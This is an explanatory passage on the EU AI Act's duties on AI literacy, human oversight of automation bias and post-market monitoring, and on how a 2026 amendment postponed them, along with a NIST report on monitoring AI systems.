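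### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules on over-reliance, but most don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, mainly AI used for listed sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or as a safety component in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
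|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning how AI works and how to use it (Article 4) | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Now |
| Design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Monitor the system after it goes on the market, following a written plan (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, probably the same dates |

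The monitoring duties in Article 72 appear to be postponed too, although the amendment doesn't name that article. They apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed. The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. A provider of a system for one of the listed uses would then have three months to use them before the December deadline.

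High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the new duties only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption may not last long for providers of AI features, because a change of model might count as a significant design change. The amendment also weakened the training duty in Article 4. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

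Official technical standards will make it easier for companies to show compliance, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

The hypothetical drafting tool probably isn't high-risk. It could become high-risk if the company used it to evaluate individual agents, because the list of sensitive uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance.

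In the United States, the March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues draws on three workshops and 87 papers and imposes no requirements. It divides monitoring into six areas: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It found no settled standards for what to measure or which thresholds should trigger action. Human factors, which includes over-reliance, had the longest list of gaps, such as how people change their behaviour as they use a system. A separate memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget sets continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies.
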